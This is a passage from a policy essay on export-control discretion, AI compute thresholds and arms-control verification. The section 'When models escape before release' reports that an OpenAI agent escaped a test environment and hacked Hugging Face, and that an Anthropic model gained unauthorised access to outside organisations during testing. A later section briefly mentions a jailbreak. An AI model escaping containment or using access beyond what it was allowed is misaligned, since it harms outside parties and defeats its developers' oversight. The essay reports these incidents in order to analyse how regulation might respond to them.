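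The formula is a checklist, since nobody can measure its terms in common units. It implies that corruption will tend to rise if officials gain discretion and nothing else changes, not that any particular official with discretion is corrupt. It also has no term for how much a favourable decision is worth to the applicant. In an invented example, an official would lose $2 million in pay and reputation if caught taking a bribe, and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, so any bribe above $200,000 is worth the risk. If better records raised the chance to 50 percent, the bribe would have to exceed $1 million. That would deter someone who wants a shop permit, but a licence for 75,000 H200 chips covers about $2.25 billion of goods at $30,000 each, so a $1 million bribe would be small by comparison.

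The formula also does not specify to whom officials should be accountable. An official who answers only to the president is accountable in one sense, but that arrangement makes it easier for the president to reward supporters.

### Bribery, favouritism, retaliation and capture

People use "corruption" for at least four different abuses, which need different evidence.

| Abuse | What happens | What would show it |
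|---|---|---|
| Bribery | An official sells a decision for personal gain | A payment linked to the decision |
| Political favouritism | Supporters do better than others with equally good cases | A comparison of many similar cases |
| Retaliation | Officials punish a critic or opponent | Milder treatment of similar firms that kept quiet, or internal records |
| Capture | Officials come to see the issue as the industry does | Decisions that follow the industry's information even when it is wrong |

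Industry can capture officials who are honest and take no bribes. An official who spends years hearing from chipmakers and rarely hears from anyone else can come to favour their interests.

### Tariff exemptions and donations

The best measurements of favouritism come from tariffs. In July 2018 the first Trump administration began putting tariffs on Chinese goods, and by September 2019 they covered almost all of the $550 billion in goods that the United States imported from China each year, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office had stated criteria, such as whether the product was available outside China, but it judged each application separately.

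*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions with companies' political connections. The study covered 7,015 applications, of which the office approved 1,022, according to the magazine Reason. Companies that spent more on lobbying won exemptions more often. Those whose political action committees had given to Republicans won them more often still, while those whose committees had given to Democrats were rejected more often.

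Only about one application in seven succeeded, so a small advantage was valuable. If a donation had added a hypothetical five percentage points, it would have raised a typical applicant's chance by about a third.

The result for Democratic donors matters most for interpreting the study. Companies that donate to either party are probably large and have good lawyers, who might win exemptions simply by explaining their cases well. If that were the only reason donations were linked to exemptions, giving to Democrats should not have hurt a company's chances. Fotak and colleagues infer that politicians and firms had quid pro quo arrangements, which goes a little further than the data support. The pattern is strong evidence that officials treated friends and opponents differently, but they could have done so without striking a bargain. Donations may also be correlated with things that officials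 had proper reasons to consider, such as a company's industry.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers add that applications meeting the stated criteria were also more likely to succeed, so politics influenced the outcomes but did not decide every case. Their findings cover one administration, and they had only begun to obtain data on the few exemptions that officials processed under President Biden.

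### Inspectors who knew where to look

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is the best evidence for trusting officials' judgement. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, run with an environmental regulator whose staff normally chose which factories to inspect. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, though random visits should have worked at least as well as the staff's own if the staff had been choosing lazily or protecting friends.

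Targeting seems to explain the disappointing result. The staff visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as one in the ordinary group, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters. The staff targeted their inspections this well despite poor information about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

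However, the inspectors chose where to look, while a licensing official chooses who gets something valuable. Inspectors can abuse their power too, by staying away from a friend's factory, and the experiment measured pollution, not bribes. The experiment is a good reason to let BIS agents follow their suspicions in choosing which chip buyers to visit, but a much weaker reason to let their superiors decide which buyers get chips.

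### The H200 approvals

Researchers can't easily repeat the tariff study for chip licences because most of the records are confidential. The available evidence consists of press reports, congressional inquiries and court cases.

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the three said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. The sources are unnamed and no documents are public. Kessler has defended the sales themselves as good for the American technology industry.

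Even if the report is right, it doesn't establish corruption. The President had already announced that he would allow these sales, and political appointees are supposed to make the civil service carry out the President's policy. A department that objects to a licence can appeal. The allegation would be more serious if Kessler had blocked appeals, or had hurried Nvidia's applications and left AMD's waiting.

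Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that Kessler sent him draft national-security licence conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits. At Kessler's request, he then presented the companies' position on a call with several government departments. This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Its heading calls the customers "Chinese Military Companies", though Alibaba denies being one.

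Regulators have good reason to ask whether a condition is workable, since there will be no sales if no customer accepts it. But when agencies write ordinary regulations, they usually publish the draft and the comments, so critics can answer the industry. Here the seller spoke for the buyers in private, and rival firms and outside security experts had no draft to comment on. If the summary is accurate, this created an obvious risk of regulatory capture, although the summary doesn't show how many of the edits officials accepted.

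### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that US investigators suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department, published on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June they inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

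The joint statement does not mention that Nvidia's lawyer had contacted the investigators. In August 2025 Teter emailed them about the case and wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to do so, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly. Some officials still thought the contact had broken procedure. People told the Times that the government moved the case to the Justice Department to keep the investigation from being compromised, according to *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (Slashdot, 2026).

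Teter's account in the House Foreign Affairs Committee summary is similar. He said that he told Kessler about a "strange issue" and that Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

A Commerce spokesperson says the department acted "strictly by the book", according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026). As of 1 December, the site listed no public charges and no payment to any official.

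If contacting the agents was meant to protect Megaspeed, it failed. The agents refused to talk, and the company now faces a criminal investigation. But an agent who finds a superior's name in a company's email has reason to worry, whatever the superior intended. The transfer also interrupted months of work.

The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is harder to explain. Commerce blacklisted the company on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection (Inquisitr, *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO*, 2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites unnamed officials who say that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and early November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson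 denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick at a meeting and did not immediately comment on the other claims. Asked about Lutnick, Trump said, "He might have delayed it" (Public Trust Tracker).

Fear of a trade war fits the facts better than a wish to avoid alerting Megaspeed. Investigators sometimes keep a suspect off a public list for that second reason, but Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since at least June 2025. Delaying a listing for fear of a trade war is a policy judgement, not a favour. Nvidia itself blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 according to the joint statement, or in October according to Teter. He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the equipment makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. The delay still mattered because all of them would have learned of a public listing at once.

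The senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation into the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

### The reported Emirati investment

The UAE chip agreement raises a question about the President's own interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, days before the January 2025 inauguration, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed had agreed to buy a large stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs G42, which was to receive a fifth of the chips under the preliminary agreement reached four months later. The White House denies that private business influenced the chip decision, and World Liberty has said that Trump had no part in the transaction.

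The order of events is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an exchange, as with the donations before the Chinasat-8 satellite waiver. The UAE had wanted American chips well before the reported investment, and Saudi Arabia's Humain later received a licence for as many chips as G42 did, though neither fact rules out influence. The possible conflict of interest is more direct than it was in 1998 because the reported money went into a family business rather than a party's campaign fund.

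A published national cap would have set the UAE's basic allowance regardless of who had invested in what. Officials instead negotiated the allowance privately, so even an honest administration would struggle to show that the investment made no difference.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic alleges that the Pentagon retaliated against it in a dispute over military use of its Claude models. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply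 chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The Pentagon used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

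The rulings address different legal bases, so neither cancels the other. They illustrate how hard it is to prove retaliation. Any customer can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and the Pentagon could have bought another company's models. But the designation also restricted what contractors could use, and whether that was a precaution or a punishment depends on officials' motives. A broad national-security test lets them offer a lawful reason either way. Other developers may keep their objections to themselves, as encryption researchers did when they feared being refused their next licence.

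### Companies can buy rules too

If a government replaces discretion with rules, companies will lobby whoever writes the rules. In January 2002, the computer threshold rose just enough to exempt the servers that an industry coalition wanted to sell. Firms also lobby over tariff suspensions, in which Congress temporarily lifts the duty on a product, even though these are published laws that benefit any importer of the product. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free?*, studied suspension bills from 1999 to 2006 using a model in which firms sway legislators by telling them how much a tariff is worth and by spending on lobbying.

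A general rule has some protection against lobbying, because changing it usually helps a firm's rivals as well. Suppose a higher limit would be worth $20 million to each of five chipmakers. None would spend more than $20 million to get it, and each would like the others to pay. A firm seeking a waiver worth $100 million to itself alone would spend up to that much. The protection is weak for AI chips, because Nvidia would get most of the gain from any higher limit. An exception can also be so narrow that it is a deal written as a rule. For example, the performance limits of January 2026 let through the H200, which Trump had promised to allow the month before.

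When an industry has shaped a rule, outsiders can at least see the rule and check the justification for it, as GAO's auditors did with the 2002 computer threshold.

### Safeguards that change the odds

A public register of decisions would make the other safeguards easier to use. The tariff study was possible because the Trade Representative's office published applications and outcomes. This allowed researchers to detect the favouritism, although it did not prevent it. After a delay, BIS could publish the buyer, quantity and outcome for each chip licence, along with the number of departments that objected. If the register also logged outside contacts, it would cover approaches like Teter's.

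Published reasons give auditors and judges something to test. A register might show that one buyer received 75,000 chips and another none, but only reasons would show whether the difference followed from a principle officials apply to everyone. Officials can black out intelligence sources and still name the requirement an applicant failed to meet. Decisions not to act, such as leaving a company off the Entity List, need reasons as well. Commerce could be required to tell Congress, in confidence, whenever it has not answered another department's listing request within a month or two.

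Recusal takes an official with a conflict of interest off the case. Moving the Megaspeed inquiry to the Justice Department had a similar effect, though it caused a pause. But the federal conflict-of-interest statute that makes officials step aside does not apply to the President, who also decides the final appeal in a disputed licence. Congress could instead require a president's family companies to disclose foreign investments before officials decide anything that affects the investor.

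Independent review helps only if it is quick. The California court granted Anthropic a temporary order (a preliminary injunction) in March 2026, but the company waited until August for the court's full decision and until late September for the ruling on the other designation. Commerce lifted the June order before any judge had ruled on it. A panel with security clearances and a two-week deadline could help a company more than a court that rules after the company has lost its customers.

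All of these raise the chance that someone will notice a bad decision. For a licence worth billions, that may not be enough to deter a firm or an official, so it also helps to make each decision worth less. Publishing a cap on what any one buyer can receive and offering the same terms to every firm that qualifies both do this.

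## Which keeps up when AI capabilities change quickly?

A published cap is useful only while its number still tracks the danger. For AI models, lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. That number is easy to write into a law, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation.

### Why lawmakers count operations

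A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody can predict that early whether the finished model will be able to write malware. A developer using 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would have a total of 8 × 10¹⁸ a second. At that rate, training would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations and about two weeks to reach 10²⁵.

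Training compute was also a fair proxy for capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that developers had found "scaling laws" for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. As they added compute and data, the model's errors fell at a roughly predictable rate. Large training runs also need scarce chips, so regulators could track who was attempting one, and the duties fell on a few rich companies.

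The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

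Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can contest the presumption in that notification. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), its argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission is not persuaded, the duties apply. The developer therefore has to make the case for a model above 10²⁵, while the Commission has to make it for a model below.

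California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations.

The federal government has twice adopted and later dropped a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety used it, as did the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights. President Trump's June 2026 order relies instead on a classified test of hacking ability.

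### How a fixed number decays

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take far fewer in two years:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵.

That is about a ninth of California's threshold and only just above the EU's. About five weeks later it would be below the EU's too.

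Researchers disagree widely about the real rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates threefold a year, but it relies on the falling price of running models, which is only indirect evidence about training them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, reviews estimates for training that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level. Its estimate depends partly on the author's subjective weights.

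| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁶ operations becomes after two years | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50× | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | Just under 7 months |

The faster rates may exaggerate how quickly small groups can catch up. Ho describes experiments in which a modern model design cut the compute needed by about 6-fold at one scale and 26-fold at a scale 30 times larger. If large models behave the same way, someone with few chips gains less from better methods than a leading company does.

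Leading companies are also using more compute, so more models cross each threshold. Epoch AI estimates that 33 models released or announced by about mid-2025 took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and it could not rule out another 22. The 33 include GPT-4, released in March 2023, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. The first model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 projection falls to 61 if investment slows and rises to 528 if it booms.

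Regulators therefore have reasons to move the threshold in both directions. To catch a particular capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, they have to keep lowering it. On the threefold estimate, 10²⁶ should fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. But they have to raise it if they want to cover only the most advanced models. The largest training runs have been growing about 4.6-fold a year, which would take the threshold to 2.1 × 10²⁷ over the same period, nearly 200 times the lowered figure.

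The AI Act leaves open whether to raise or lower its threshold. A recital in the law's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but more efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only frontier models.

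The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new statute, but it has been slow to do so. In October 2025 its research arm published six studies covering compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and how many people a model reaches, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). An internal note listed a threshold review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

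Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as amended to July. Hesitating may be sensible, since a higher threshold would release companies from their duties just as enforcement began. But the Commission can't blame the delay on the law, which gives it the power to adapt the threshold.

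### Capability that training compute doesn't count

A model can become more capable without extra training if it does more computing when people use it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and none of that work counts towards a training threshold. According to summaries in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning was as big an advance on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. OpenAI's GPT-5 also used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

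Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. This is less of a problem for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ than for one of 10²⁶. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably exceeded 10²⁵, because OpenAI likely built them on a large model, but that smaller versions such as o3-mini probably did not.

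Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can save even more compute. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the BERT model's capabilities using 3 percent of the compute. At that ratio, someone could copy a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using 3 × 10²⁴, which is below both the EU and California thresholds. BERT was tiny by current standards, so the saving may be smaller for a frontier model. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes, included models distilled from a covered model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

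An agent can also divide a task among several models. If it uses five models that each took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, their training total is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but each model is still below the EU's threshold. Caputo warns that the AI Act's focus on "models" is becoming a liability as systems and agents become important sources of risk.

### What else a law could measure

Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about more directly than training compute does. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model by its performance on suitable benchmarks, however much compute it was trained with. But a developer learns its result only after paying for the training, and officials still have to decide which models to test. Caputo therefore expects the 10²⁵ compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. Another problem, Ho notes, is that models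 reach the top scores too quickly for most benchmarks to track progress over long periods.

A relative threshold rises as frontier models use more training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. A law could use the same definition, or it could cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Epoch AI's median projection is that only about 11 notable models would meet the one-tenth threshold in 2030, so regulators' workload would stay manageable.

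But a developer cannot work out its rank without knowing how much compute its rivals used, which they often keep secret. That removes much of the benefit of a numerical threshold. A relative threshold would also miss a new model that was as useful to an attacker as today's most dangerous one if larger models had since filled the top ten.

Ball would regulate the company rather than the model. Developers now update their models' weights almost weekly, so a law that applies to "the model" has to define when an update creates a new one. A law that applies to the company can cover its security practices and every model it builds, including those it only uses internally.

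California's revenue test partly follows this approach, but a start-up with billions from investors and few sales could train the world's most capable model and still avoid the heaviest duties. Ball's own proposal is voluntary. Developers that meet the standards of a government-approved private certifier would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Careless developers could stay out, but they would not have that protection.

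Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They recommend that lawmakers provide a way to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. That would help with reasoning models and distillation, because no threshold based on the number of training operations captures them well.

### How long each instrument takes

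The record since 2021 allows a rough comparison of speed.

| Instrument | Start | In force or published | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute: the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | More than 4 years, then another year for enforcement |
| Amendment: the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | About 8 months |
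| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Drafting, September 2024 | July 2025 | About 10 months |
| Interim rule: the revised US chip limits | Publication, October 2023 | November 2023 | About a month |
| "Is informed" letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Hours |

The AI Act adapted during its long passage. The Commission proposed it before ChatGPT was released, and the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), shows that the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later. The 2026 amendment moved much faster, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026). It was also a simpler change, because one of its main effects was to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems. Companies were still waiting for technical standards that Europe's standards bodies had failed to deliver by April 2025, and then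 by August.

The code of practice filled a similar gap for general-purpose models, but developers don't have to sign it, and following it doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would.

The table leaves out the time officials took to decide they needed to act. The 2023 chip limits applied within about a month of publication, but Nvidia had been selling a chip designed to get around the old ones for nearly a year. Officials sent Anthropic its letter within a day of Amazon's warning but took more than a year to restrict Nvidia's H20. The instrument was equally fast in both cases, but officials were quicker to use it on Anthropic. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even a quick letter comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights.

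### When models escape before release

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Act's drafters seem not to have expected this kind of problem. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. One topic of the requests was whether companies test models in environments the models cannot escape.

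The dispute is over whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development activity on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* explains that the exemption is meant to support innovation and protect freedom of science. The exemption suits models that can hurt outsiders only after release, but these agents did so while their developers were still testing them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a question of whether the law covers models that escape.

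Some lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a developer releases a system internally, since its own staff are then using it. This argument is stronger for an agent that employees use every day than for one that only ever ran in a test. Also, if a model was already on sale when the company tested it, the exemption's words "prior to" don't obviously cover the test.

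The Commission has strong powers if it can show that the Act applies. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, five or six months after OpenAI disclosed its breach. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

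If the Commission reads the exemption narrowly, it can act without waiting for an amendment, but the law will in effect change for every company that relied on the broader reading, even though its text stays the same. If the Commission reads the exemption broadly, the gap stays open until legislators close it. Judging by the Digital Omnibus, that would take at least eight months, and probably longer for a change that adds duties.

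### Whether officials notice

Officials with complete discretion would not have faced the dispute over the exemption, but they would still have needed to know about the two break-outs, which the companies disclosed. In October the Commission was still asking whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

Fable's jailbreak followed a similar pattern. Amazon's researchers found it, but the National Security Agency could check their work within a day. That is decent evidence that the US government has people who can understand a specific hacking finding, but weaker evidence that they would have found the flaw themselves. Anthropic later promised government testers earlier access and more computing power, which suggests they had been short of both. According to Caputo, the main US civilian testing body, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had by early 2025 mostly evaluated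 models in partnership with their developers. Testers who work this way depend on what the companies let them see.

The EU's power to designate models below its threshold also depends on regulators watching companies closely. Caputo suspects that regulators were counting on having only a few leading companies to watch, and asks how the AI Office will use its scarce resources if there are many more. The Commission has put off work on the systemic risk criteria that officials would use to decide whether to designate such models, according to the internal note on its 2026 priorities.

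The testing workload is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's median projection implies that developers will release about 57 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP each year between 2027 and 2030. If a team of five needed six weeks to test one model (an invented figure), it could test eight a year, and a government would need seven teams to test every model once. Retesting after major updates would require more teams.

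With a threshold, those teams at least know where to start. The EU gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission of any model above 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission should hear about all of them, including those from companies it has never dealt with. The Commerce Department's power to send letters comes with no such duty, so officials may first hear of a dangerous model from its developer's announcement or from a competitor.

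## Which can other states verify?

A government can summon a developer in its own country and demand answers, even if it first learned of a dangerous model from the developer's announcement, but a rival state can't. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to judge from outside whether the other was complying, and a false accusation could end the agreement just as a breach could.

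Suppose two rival states promised not to build "dangerously large" AI data centres, and one then built a site with 200,000 chips. The other would protest, the builder would reply that 200,000 chips aren't dangerous, and neither could prove the other wrong. If they had agreed on a limit of 100,000 chips, the builder could still lie about how many it had, but it could no longer dispute what the agreement meant. Rivals therefore have reason to prefer a numerical limit that matches the danger poorly to a good description that nobody can check.

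### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. For missiles, the two sides counted the warheads actually on board. Inspectors could arrive at a base at short notice, pick a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts covered to hide their design.

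That method fails for bombers, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on them, so an inspector would count zero. The negotiators settled on a "somewhat arbitrary" rule that counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, far fewer than it could carry. According to New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, the United States had 60 nuclear-capable bombers at the time, 44 B-52s and 16 B-2s. They counted as 60 warheads but could have carried between 960 and 1,200. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the rule "fake" and objected that each side could use the spare room under the limit to put more warheads on fast ballistic missiles. The rule left the United States room for 1,490 missile warheads, compared with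 590 if each bomber had counted as 16.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that satellites could count Russia's bombers but not the warheads stored at their bases, and that the previous treaty had undercounted bomber weapons too. This is a good answer, because a more accurate rule would have relied on a number neither side could check. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, so undercounting their weapons matters less than undercounting those on missiles would.

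The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. It promised to respect the main limits but no longer carried out the verification measures, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In January 2025 the State Department said Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports. The department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. The agreed count let Washington say how big the suspected breach was, but it could not confirm whether the breach had happened without inspectors.

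In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no formal agreement to follow it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Wolf (2026) reported that within a week of the expiry, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as Washington did.

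The six months ended in August. A source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said there was no dialogue between the two governments. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and committed themselves to "upholding strategic stability and international security" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026), but no inspector could test compliance with that commitment.

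The United States and Russia may still be within New START's limits. But each has missiles that can hold more warheads than they carry, and satellites can't detect warheads being added. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team for the treaty, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead in a race to add warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

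### Chemical weapons and germs

Chemicals are harder to count than missiles because many have innocent uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore combines a standard with lists. The standard bans every toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the quantity fits that purpose, so a country may use chlorine to clean drinking water but not to fill a bomb. The convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules. Members must declare the plants that handle them above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit those plants.

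The general ban covers chemicals that the schedules miss. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The schedules did not include Novichoks, so a laboratory making them had no routine duty to declare them, but the general ban already made it illegal to use one as a weapon. In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichoks to the strictest schedule, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found in his blood a closely related agent that the new entries didn't cover. Russia again denied involvement.

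Inspectors depend on states to make complete declarations. By July 2023, they had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, never satisfied the OPCW that it had declared everything. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined, which Syria denied.

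The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also defines what it bans by purpose, but it has no lists and no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant, but Moscow did not admit the military's role until 1992.

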